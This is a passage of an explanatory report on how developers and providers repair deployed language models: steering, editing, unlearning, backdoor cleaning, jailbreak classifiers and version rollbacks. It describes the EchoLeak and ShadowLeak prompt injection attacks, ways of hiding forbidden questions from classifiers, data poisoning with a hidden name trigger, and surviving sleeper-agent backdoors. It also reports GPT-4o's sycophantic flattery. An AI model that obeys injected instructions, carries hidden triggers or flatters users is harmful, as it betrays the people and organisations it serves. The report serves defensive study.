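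Most of the repairs did well only on the variants. With the CAST method, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts, up from 31.2%, and its MMLU score fell by just 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered dropped by 26 points. On a small Gemma model, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.5 points and the share of neighbours answered by 22 points. The bluntest method, which steers every request towards refusal, left Gemma answering only 28% of the harmless prompts. The AlphaSteer method had the best result, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40% to 93%, and the model still answered 94% of the harmless ones, but its MMLU score fell by almost five points. These are small models, and steering is only one kind of repair, but the same test would suit the others. For the email assistant, the harmless neighbours would be genuine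 customer requests worded much like an attack.

Direct edits can do subtler harm, such as weakening a model's ability to judge which documents to trust. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked about facts that the edits had not touched. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59% correctly. After edits with a cautiously tuned LoRA, accuracy was 47%, but the MMLU score had not changed, so a company that checked only general knowledge would have approved the update. After edits with MEMIT, accuracy was 45%. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected the model's judgement of documents, so the edits themselves seem to have caused the loss. Anand deliberately made the test hard by having every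 question retrieve conflicting documents, and 1,000 edits is a lot for a security repair. Still, such a loss matters for an email assistant, which constantly has to decide which messages to believe.

Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method, all with published settings. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to the level of guessing on MMLU. The usual editing test, which checks whether the model has learned each new fact, still gave a perfect score. *KLOD* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models forgot previous edits as new ones accumulated. Even a single successful edit may be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models do poorly when asked whether a statement of the new fact is true.

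Many operators will never patch a model piece by piece and will move to the developer's next version instead. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the new model got 25% to 29% of the old model's correct answers wrong in each of the five updates, even though average accuracy rose in four of them. The move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly.

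Some of those losses probably came from lucky guesses by the old models, which answered fewer than half the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The losses were concentrated among their low-confidence answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the losses ranged from 2.6% to 24% and were smallest where the old model was already very good at the task. An operator can therefore expect a new version to keep most, but not all, of what the old one did reliably.

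Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of questions most at risk back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they present, by 1.8 points. It is also an awkward remedy after a security update, because the old version still has the flaw.

The size of the loss also depends on the operator's prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and found that a newer version cannot simply replace an older one, as is commonly assumed. For nearly all model families, updates broke more judgements when the prompt had the model work from a rubric than when it gave a simpler instruction. A company therefore cannot predict from a developer's published scores how its own assistant will behave after an update. It has to run a sample of its own mail through both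 versions, using its own system prompt.

### Whether unlearned material stays gone

A model that no longer outputs a customer's address may still store it. Retraining the model without the address would remove it, and unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation. Further training can distinguish a retrained model from an unlearned one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that an unlearned model tends to recover the removed material when trained on harmless data that does not contain it, whereas a retrained model should not.

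Very little training can restore knowledge that was removed from a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model from which researchers had removed knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. The experimenters concluded that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of a 7-billion-parameter model's removed biology knowledge returned after 200 training steps with eight texts each. The method under test, K-FADE, resisted relearning best when the new texts were ordinary encyclopedia articles, but not when they covered related biology.

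A company could accidentally undo a developer's repair. If it downloads an open-weight model from which the developer has removed dangerous knowledge and fine-tunes it on its own correspondence, some of that knowledge may come back without anyone noticing. A provider that keeps control of the weights is better able to preserve the repair. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests saving the change that unlearning made to the weights and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute.

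Researchers are developing unlearning methods that are harder to reverse. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods are vulnerable because they mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and further training easily changes these back. A method that works on the weaker patterns resisted recovery substantially better in tests on biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But an attacker may not need to train the model at all. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly forgotten private information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. An operator who has unlearned customer data should therefore avoid exposing those scores to outsiders.

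Unlearning can also remove too much. A developer who deletes knowledge about dangerous viruses may damage the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, and a broad test such as MMLU contains few questions that would reveal the damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests for it with safe, expert-level questions from just outside the forbidden area. It also tests whether jailbreaks or examples placed in the prompt can recover the forgotten material.

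### Cleaning a poisoned model

If an employee notices an AI assistant forwarding customer records after a message with an odd subject line, the developer could fine-tune the model to handle that message properly. *Patcher* warns that this may fix only the response to that message, because the hidden trigger can still work in others. The developer first has to work out which part of the message set off the behaviour.

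Developers can remove a backdoor fairly reliably if they identify its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) planted backdoors in an agent built on Qwen3-8B. The triggers included a city's name, a language and a formal writing style, and the planted actions included emailing an outsider and transferring money. When the researchers trained the model on examples that contained a known trigger but showed normal behaviour, the malicious action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and its rate fell to 1–2% in the other three.

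More often, the defender suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. For this case, Huang and colleagues tested planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, in the hope that the original would go with it. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived intact, survived in a weaker form or was rerouted, so the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. After this step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

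When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities, the original action never survived the first step intact. A defender could therefore plant several kinds of trigger in turn, but cannot list every kind an attacker might have chosen. When the researchers had planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. One cleaned model behaved normally, but its internal activity still showed traces of the old trigger.

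These results are encouraging, but they come from an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers had planted its backdoors themselves, so they could check whether the original trigger still worked, which a real defender could not do. An attacker may also build a backdoor to survive such cleaning. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training on attacks designed to provoke the behaviour may even have taught those models to recognise their triggers better.

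Other repairs look for the backdoor inside the model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that finds the direction in which a backdoor shifts the model's internal activity, then edits the weights to suppress that shift. The edit preserves the activity behind refusals of harmful requests. Afterward, the model's activity looked the same with and without the trigger. Two rival methods in the paper's comparison rely on things a defender may not have. One trains on prompts containing the trigger, and the other compares the poisoned model with a clean variant. A company that has a clean variant would usually do better to switch to it.

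Retraining without the poisoned data avoids these doubts, if the developer can find that data. Fine-tuning a small model on each suspicious batch to see whether it misbehaves can miss data that appears harmless alone but creates a backdoor when mixed with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) demonstrates this. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the tests with other names or no name.

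The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though the effect was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming the criteria for grading its work, all under one unusual system prompt. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the change.

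The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two features, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. Training on them alone ties German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple statistical model of this, the share L of the trait that appears in conversation when someone mentions the trigger is

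L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76. If the added data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This matches the German experiment, in which general instruction data in place of the clean lists produced no German.

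A developer therefore cannot establish that a batch of data is safe by testing it on its own, or assume that mixing it with good data makes it safe. The experiments used small models and mixed both kinds of data in a single round of fine-tuning, so they do not show that later training on clean data would make an already poisoned model worse. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing sources, but have not tested this as a general defence. In their experiment, deleting the names from every example eliminated the German answers in all nine settings. But they knew that the name was the trigger, while a developer with a suspicious batch would have to guess which feature to delete.

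## Fixing a hosted service around the model

A provider that hosts a model can leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, or serve a different version. Such changes can take effect within hours. Five are common:

| Change | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate use it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Misbehaviour that a plain instruction can prevent | Attacks worded to get around the instruction | Tasks the instruction covers by accident |
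| Input and output classifiers | Attacks that resemble the training examples | New disguises, and attacks that look like ordinary business | Harmless requests on similar subjects |
| Tool permissions | Every attack that needs the tool | Attacks that get data out some other way | Every real task that needs the tool |
| Rate limits | Attacks that take many attempts | Attacks that work first time or come from many accounts | Unusually heavy use by honest customers |
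| Version served | Flaws that the latest update introduced | Flaws that the other version shares | Work that depends on the latest version's improvements |

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. For the email assistant, the provider could add a sentence telling the model never to act on emailed requests for customer records, and the model would receive it with the next message. An attacker may find wording that gets around the new sentence, and it can also cause new problems. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to be less wordy, and LeadDev reports that the instruction capped responses at 25 words between tool calls. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Even a one-line edit therefore needs regression tests, which use up some of the time it saves.

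Removing a tool stops attacks that depend on it, however the attacker words the message. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, describes an organisation that disables its chatbot's email function after a prompt injection attack abuses it. Staff then have to send every reply themselves. A narrower restriction may be enough, but it has to match the attack. Allowing the chatbot to reply only to the original sender would not help, because that is the attacker, but allowing it to look up only the sender's own record would protect everyone else's.

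Even a function that people don't usually think of as a tool, such as displaying links, can be dangerous. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, could leak data through links in its answers. Amazon stopped the assistant from displaying working links, so users lost the useful ones as well.

Rate limits slow repeated attempts. If one email in a hundred succeeds, an attacker limited to ten a day has about a 10% chance of success that day, compared with 87% for 200 emails. But the attacker can still send 200 by writing from 20 addresses, and a customer with an urgent problem may reach the limit by accident. A cap on how many customer records the assistant can read in an hour is harder to evade, because it applies to all senders together. It would limit the size of a theft but not prevent one.

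### Teaching a classifier a new attack

An input classifier estimates how likely a request is to be an attack, and the service refuses the request if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking each new kind soon after it appears. Much of the earlier research looked for defences that would withstand every attack, and attackers broke some of those defences within hours of release. The procedure starts with a single successful jailbreak, which a provider might find through monitoring or a researcher's report. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and imitates it for other harmful requests. If the original hid a question about explosives in an unfinished Python script, the imitations might hide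 questions about fraud in similar scripts. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each kind of jailbreak and fine-tuned a classifier on these and ordinary requests. They then set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests at about the previous level.

They tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6%. For variants it had not seen, such as a request in Morse code when the example used a different cipher, the rate fell by 93.6%. Much of the benefit came from the imitations, which cut the share of attacks that the fine-tuned classifier let through across both groups from about 12% to about 1.3%.

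The same experiment tested two simpler repairs. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to search for. The filter cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold but worked noticeably less well against the variants. The other repair added a protective instruction to each user's prompt. It did relatively well at first but hardly improved with more imitations, so a provider might use it while a classifier is still in training.

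Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so they did not test the updated classifier against attackers who probe it and adapt. The procedure also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. It suits misuse in which each success does little harm, because the provider can respond before the harm adds up. With the email assistant, one success could expose the whole customer database. Updating the classifier afterward would protect other companies, but not the one whose records were already exposed.

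A provider can also train classifiers before any particular attack appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic's researchers trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about forbidden content. The system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

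*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design, which used separate classifiers for requests and replies. An attacker could scatter parts of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model reply in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

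The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request while the model is still writing. This needed 50% more computing, so they put a less demanding check in front of it. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model computed while producing its reply. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier for a second check.

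The researchers compared the systems by having people try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Computing use is relative to that of the older pair of classifiers.

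| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

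The saving in computing is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because successful attacks are so rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the main programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, broke the third system with jailbreaks that worked across the forbidden questions.

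The final system would have refused one real request in 2,000, and some of those may have been genuine attacks. In this trial the classifiers only recorded their decisions, which lets a provider measure false alarms before they affect customers. The rate was this low partly because few ordinary requests resemble questions about weapons. But the hidden line in an email can look just like office correspondence, which makes it much harder for a classifier to detect.

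### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711), which let a single email make Copilot leak this material.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account of the attack. An attacker's email with hidden instructions sat in an employee's mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and wrote sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

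The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards. The prompt injection classifier missed the email because it read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise every way of writing one. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched material from elsewhere. The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email on its own, so withholding that permission from an assistant is not enough if its answers can load images from the internet.

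Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix on Microsoft's servers to May. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

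Customers had nothing to install, so they avoided the wait that users of Red Hat's vLLM products faced. A provider can change a hosted service within hours once it knows what to change, but Gruss counted five months from discovery to repair, which he considered very long. He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw and the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

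None of the repairs that Reddy and Gujral describe change the model's weights. Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, though Copilot may then miss relevant information. These changes block particular routes into and out of the system, but they do not make the model less likely to follow instructions it finds in an email.

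Aim's statements conflict on whether Copilot customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the firm's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting should have kept the attacker's message away from the model, though it would make the assistant of little use to an organisation that needs it to answer its own customers. In any case, Copilot customers learned of the flaw only after Microsoft had fixed it.

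Similar flaws have appeared before and since. Microsoft fixed one in July 2024 that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. In June 2026, it assigned an identifier to SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis had found in Copilot's enterprise search. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and published the identifier only for transparency. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that SearchLeak chained three bugs and could expose emails, calendar entries and files. Each flaw leaked data by a different route, so fixing one does not show that an assistant can no longer leak.

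Customers of a hosted service may also be unable to tell whether anyone has attacked them. A flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's monitoring could have missed the theft. The customer would have needed OpenAI's logs to find out.

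### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact timeline of a prompt change followed by a rollback:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
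|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the prompt first, as a quick way to reduce the worst of the behaviour while it prepared the rollback. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

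The rollback worked because the update had caused the fault and the previous version was still available. Rolling back would do little against the hidden line in an email, because the older version is also susceptible to it, perhaps more so.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably contributed to the sycophancy. A comparison test is even less likely to reveal a security flaw, because users have no reason to mark an assistant down for a weakness that nobody exploits during the test.

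OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user data look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### Pinned versions and silent updates

OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company that builds a product on a hosted model can often avoid such surprises by pinning a version, which means that its software requests a particular release of the model and the provider keeps serving it. The regressions that Sheng and Lu found between versions are a good reason to do this.

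But a pinned version also keeps its flaws. A company that stays on Claude Opus 4.8 to keep its email assistant predictable, for example, accepts almost three times the prompt injection risk that Gray Swan's test found for Claude Opus 5. To upgrade, someone has to notice the newer figures, test the new model on the company's own mail and change the setting. This may not happen if the assistant seems to be working well.

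If the provider moves all customers to new weights without notice, it fixes the flaw sooner but may break their products. A customer's assistant might start formatting its replies in a way the customer's other software can't read, and the customer's engineers may then spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

Pinning the weights does not freeze the rest of the service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes complaints caused by three changes: the Claude Code instruction of April 2026, a lower default for how much the model reasons, and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. The weights stayed the same, and customers using the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble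 telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

The separation also lets a provider protect customers on a pinned model from a new attack by placing an updated classifier in front of it. A classifier that reads only text can work with many model versions at once, but the linear probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system reads one model's internal activations, so the provider would have to train another for each version it still serves. Customers may also notice the new refusals, and changing filters without telling them can break their products, just as changing the weights can.

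Three practices reduce the conflict over versions. The first is preview access, which lets customers try a new version before it replaces the old one. Sotiropoulos suggests a quarterly test programme offered through versioned interfaces, and recommends that developers repeat security testing for every major update as if it were a new model. A company could use the preview to compare the two versions on its own mail. But a quarterly schedule is too slow for a flaw that attackers are already using, and an attacker who gets into the preview can study the new version early.

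In a staged rollout, the provider sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems and then increases the share. Sotiropoulos recommends combining this with automatic regression tests and a way to roll back. A staged rollout limits how many customers a bad update can harm, but customers waiting for the update remain exposed to the old flaw. Small early stages can also miss rare faults. If an update breaks one request in 10,000, a stage of 5,000 requests has about a 61% chance of showing no failure. Customers on different versions will also report different symptoms, which is one reason the Claude Code complaints were hard to interpret.

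A notice period gives customers time to plan their tests before a version changes or disappears. When that version has a security flaw, each extra week of notice also keeps it in use for another week. The provider can reduce the exposure by immediately restricting a dangerous tool or adding a narrow filter, explaining the change to customers, and giving notice only for the replacement of the weights. This requires a filter or restriction that works without disabling the product. If none exists, the provider must choose between breaking some customers' products early and leaving all customers exposed until the notice period ends.

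## Open-weight and stolen models that the developer cannot reach

Microsoft could fix Copilot for all its customers at once because they all used the copy on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which every operator then has to hear about, download and deploy.

Suppose the company's self-hosted assistant runs on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which the company fine-tuned on old correspondence. The fine-tuned model took up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, too much for the company's graphics card. A contractor quantized it, storing each weight less precisely in about 4 bits, which shrank the file to roughly 5 GB. The developer now publishes new weights that resist hidden instructions much better. If the company just swaps the files, it loses its fine-tuning. To keep it, the company has to repeat the training on the new weights,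 quantize the result and test the assistant on its own mail. Keeping the fine-tuning as a separate LoRA adapter may not avoid this work, because an adapter trained on the old weights can behave differently when added to new ones.

Compression can also distort the repair by rounding the weights. Four-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.08, those values are about 0.011 apart, and a repair that changes a weight by 0.002 leaves its rounded value unchanged about four times in five. Otherwise, the rounded value changes by the full 0.011. The repair is therefore preserved on average, but much less precisely. The developer's test results for the full-size model don't establish how well a compressed copy resists an attack.

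A correction may also have to pass through several other parties before it reaches the company. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit, lists the parties between a model's developer and its users: hubs that host the files, adapters who fine-tune or compress them, application developers and distribution platforms. Any of them can fail to pass the correction on. If the company's assistant came from a software firm that built it on someone else's fine-tuned version of the model, the firm may not know that the original had a flaw, and the company may not know which model it is running.

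### What the developer no longer controls

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer replace every copy, see how people use them or keep external safeguards attached. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the first problem with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could return every ChatGPT user to an earlier GPT-4o within about a day. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest hub for such files. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could keep sharing them.

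A provider that hosts its model can look for attacks in its logs, but it receives no logs from downloaded copies. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard found a jailbreak of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard told CBS News (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*) that it had reported the problem to Moonshot and received no reply. Even if Moonshot had replied promptly, it could not have told whether anyone was using the jailbreak on a private machine.

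Filters are separate programs, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Many people also remove the safeguards inside the model. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a common term for models that no longer refuse requests and found more than 8,000 results. Some are probably compressed or renamed copies of others, so the number of distinct models is likely lower.

How much the developer's loss of control matters depends on whom the flaw hurts. The hidden line in an email harms the company that runs the assistant, so the company will want the corrected weights once it hears of them. A jailbreak that yields forbidden instructions harms other people, and someone who wants those instructions has good reason to keep the old copy.

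The developer cannot patch stolen copies of a model either, and has less information about them than about open-weight models. An open-weight model has a public page with a download count and links to many of the models derived from it, but a thief need not publish anything. According to TechTarget's *AI model theft*, a thief who obtains a model's parameters and architecture can run a copy and extract data used to train it, and may retrain and republish the model. The stolen copy runs without the filters on the provider's servers. The thief can also search for attacks on it without rate limits or logs, then try the best ones on the hosted service, which may still share the weakness.

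| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a copy | Yes, on its own servers | Only if the operator installs the new version | No |
| See how people use it | Through logs | Through download counts, published descendants and internet scans | Only if the copy surfaces |
| Keep filters attached | Yes | Only if the operator chooses to run them | No |
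| Warn the people running it | Directly | Through public notices | Hardly at all |

TechTarget also counts model extraction as theft. The attacker queries a hosted model many times and trains an imitation on its answers. The imitation has different weights, so the developer would have to test it to know whether it has the same flaw. Few organisations seem to prepare for either kind of theft. In a 2024 HiddenLayer survey of 150 IT professionals, 97% said their organisations were prioritising AI security, but only 20% were planning and testing for model theft. HiddenLayer sells protection against such threats, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that few are prepared.

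### What an internet scan found

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 survey by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning firm Censys, gives the best picture of where open-weight models run. The survey looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, the survey found 175,108 hosts open to the internet in 130 countries.

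Most of the hosts appeared only intermittently. The scans recorded 36% of them just once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Over 48% of hosts advertised that their model could use tools, so a stranger who reaches one of these without a password might be able to do more than generate text.

A developer trying to warn these operators would struggle to find them. About 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. For another 16% to 19%, depending on the method, the researchers could not determine the network type. At least 201 hosts ran a standard system prompt that explicitly removes safety restrictions. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.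 The researchers judged that 7.5% of the prompts they could read could enable harmful activity.

The survey covers only machines running Ollama that their owners left open to the internet. It misses servers that careful companies keep behind firewalls, so it probably overstates how carelessly people run these models. It is still useful as a lower bound on the number of copies that no developer can reach.

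The hosts were scattered, but they ran much the same models. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days. About 72% of the quantized files they saw used 4 bits per weight, and one 4-bit format appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such a format handles certain text could affect a large share of these systems at once. The concentration could also make patching easier, because a few corrected, already quantized files would suit many operators, if they downloaded them.

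Public data show only indirectly how long outdated versions stay in use. Google and Alibaba had released the successors Gemma 3 and Qwen3 by the end of April 2025, yet Gemma2 and Qwen2 were still near the top of a survey that ran until late that year. The family names don't show which exact release a host was running, and totals for the whole period could hide a decline towards its end. Download figures suggest faster turnover. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced models less than a year old. But download counts don't show whether old copies are still running. Both findings would fit with new users choosing recent models while existing installations stay as they are.

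Some operators keep an old version on purpose. An opinion article in Entrepreneur, *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, presents this as an advantage of open weights. A company that has checked its model against hundreds of internal cases would have to repeat the work if it changed versions. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that this caution is reasonable, but the company also keeps the old version's flaws, as does a customer who pins a hosted model.

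### How well built-in safeguards survive

A developer that cannot keep filters attached to a model has to rely on safeguards in the weights, such as training to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested how well these safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight involved retraining the model, two of them on harmless data only, and the ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

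For each combination of model and method, a program tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the most damaging result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They needed this limit because a model can lose its abilities along with its safeguards. Without it, Qwen3-8B became far more compliant, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, which would make its harmful answers much less useful. A grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

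Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering does not explain all of these results. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, though much less than training on harmful data. Fine-tuning on ordinary correspondence can therefore weaken a model's refusals as well as bring back unlearned knowledge.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained specifically to resist tampering. One of the training methods, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 even before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven such defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A defence called Booster, after the researchers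 had tuned its settings, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Such training may therefore help against accidents or half-hearted attempts.

In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion. The study doesn't cover the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, which are much larger, and it tested only refusals. Still, the results with harmless data are a reason to retest a model's defence against prompt injection after any fine-tuning, even by an honest operator with no motive to remove it.

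### What a developer can do before release

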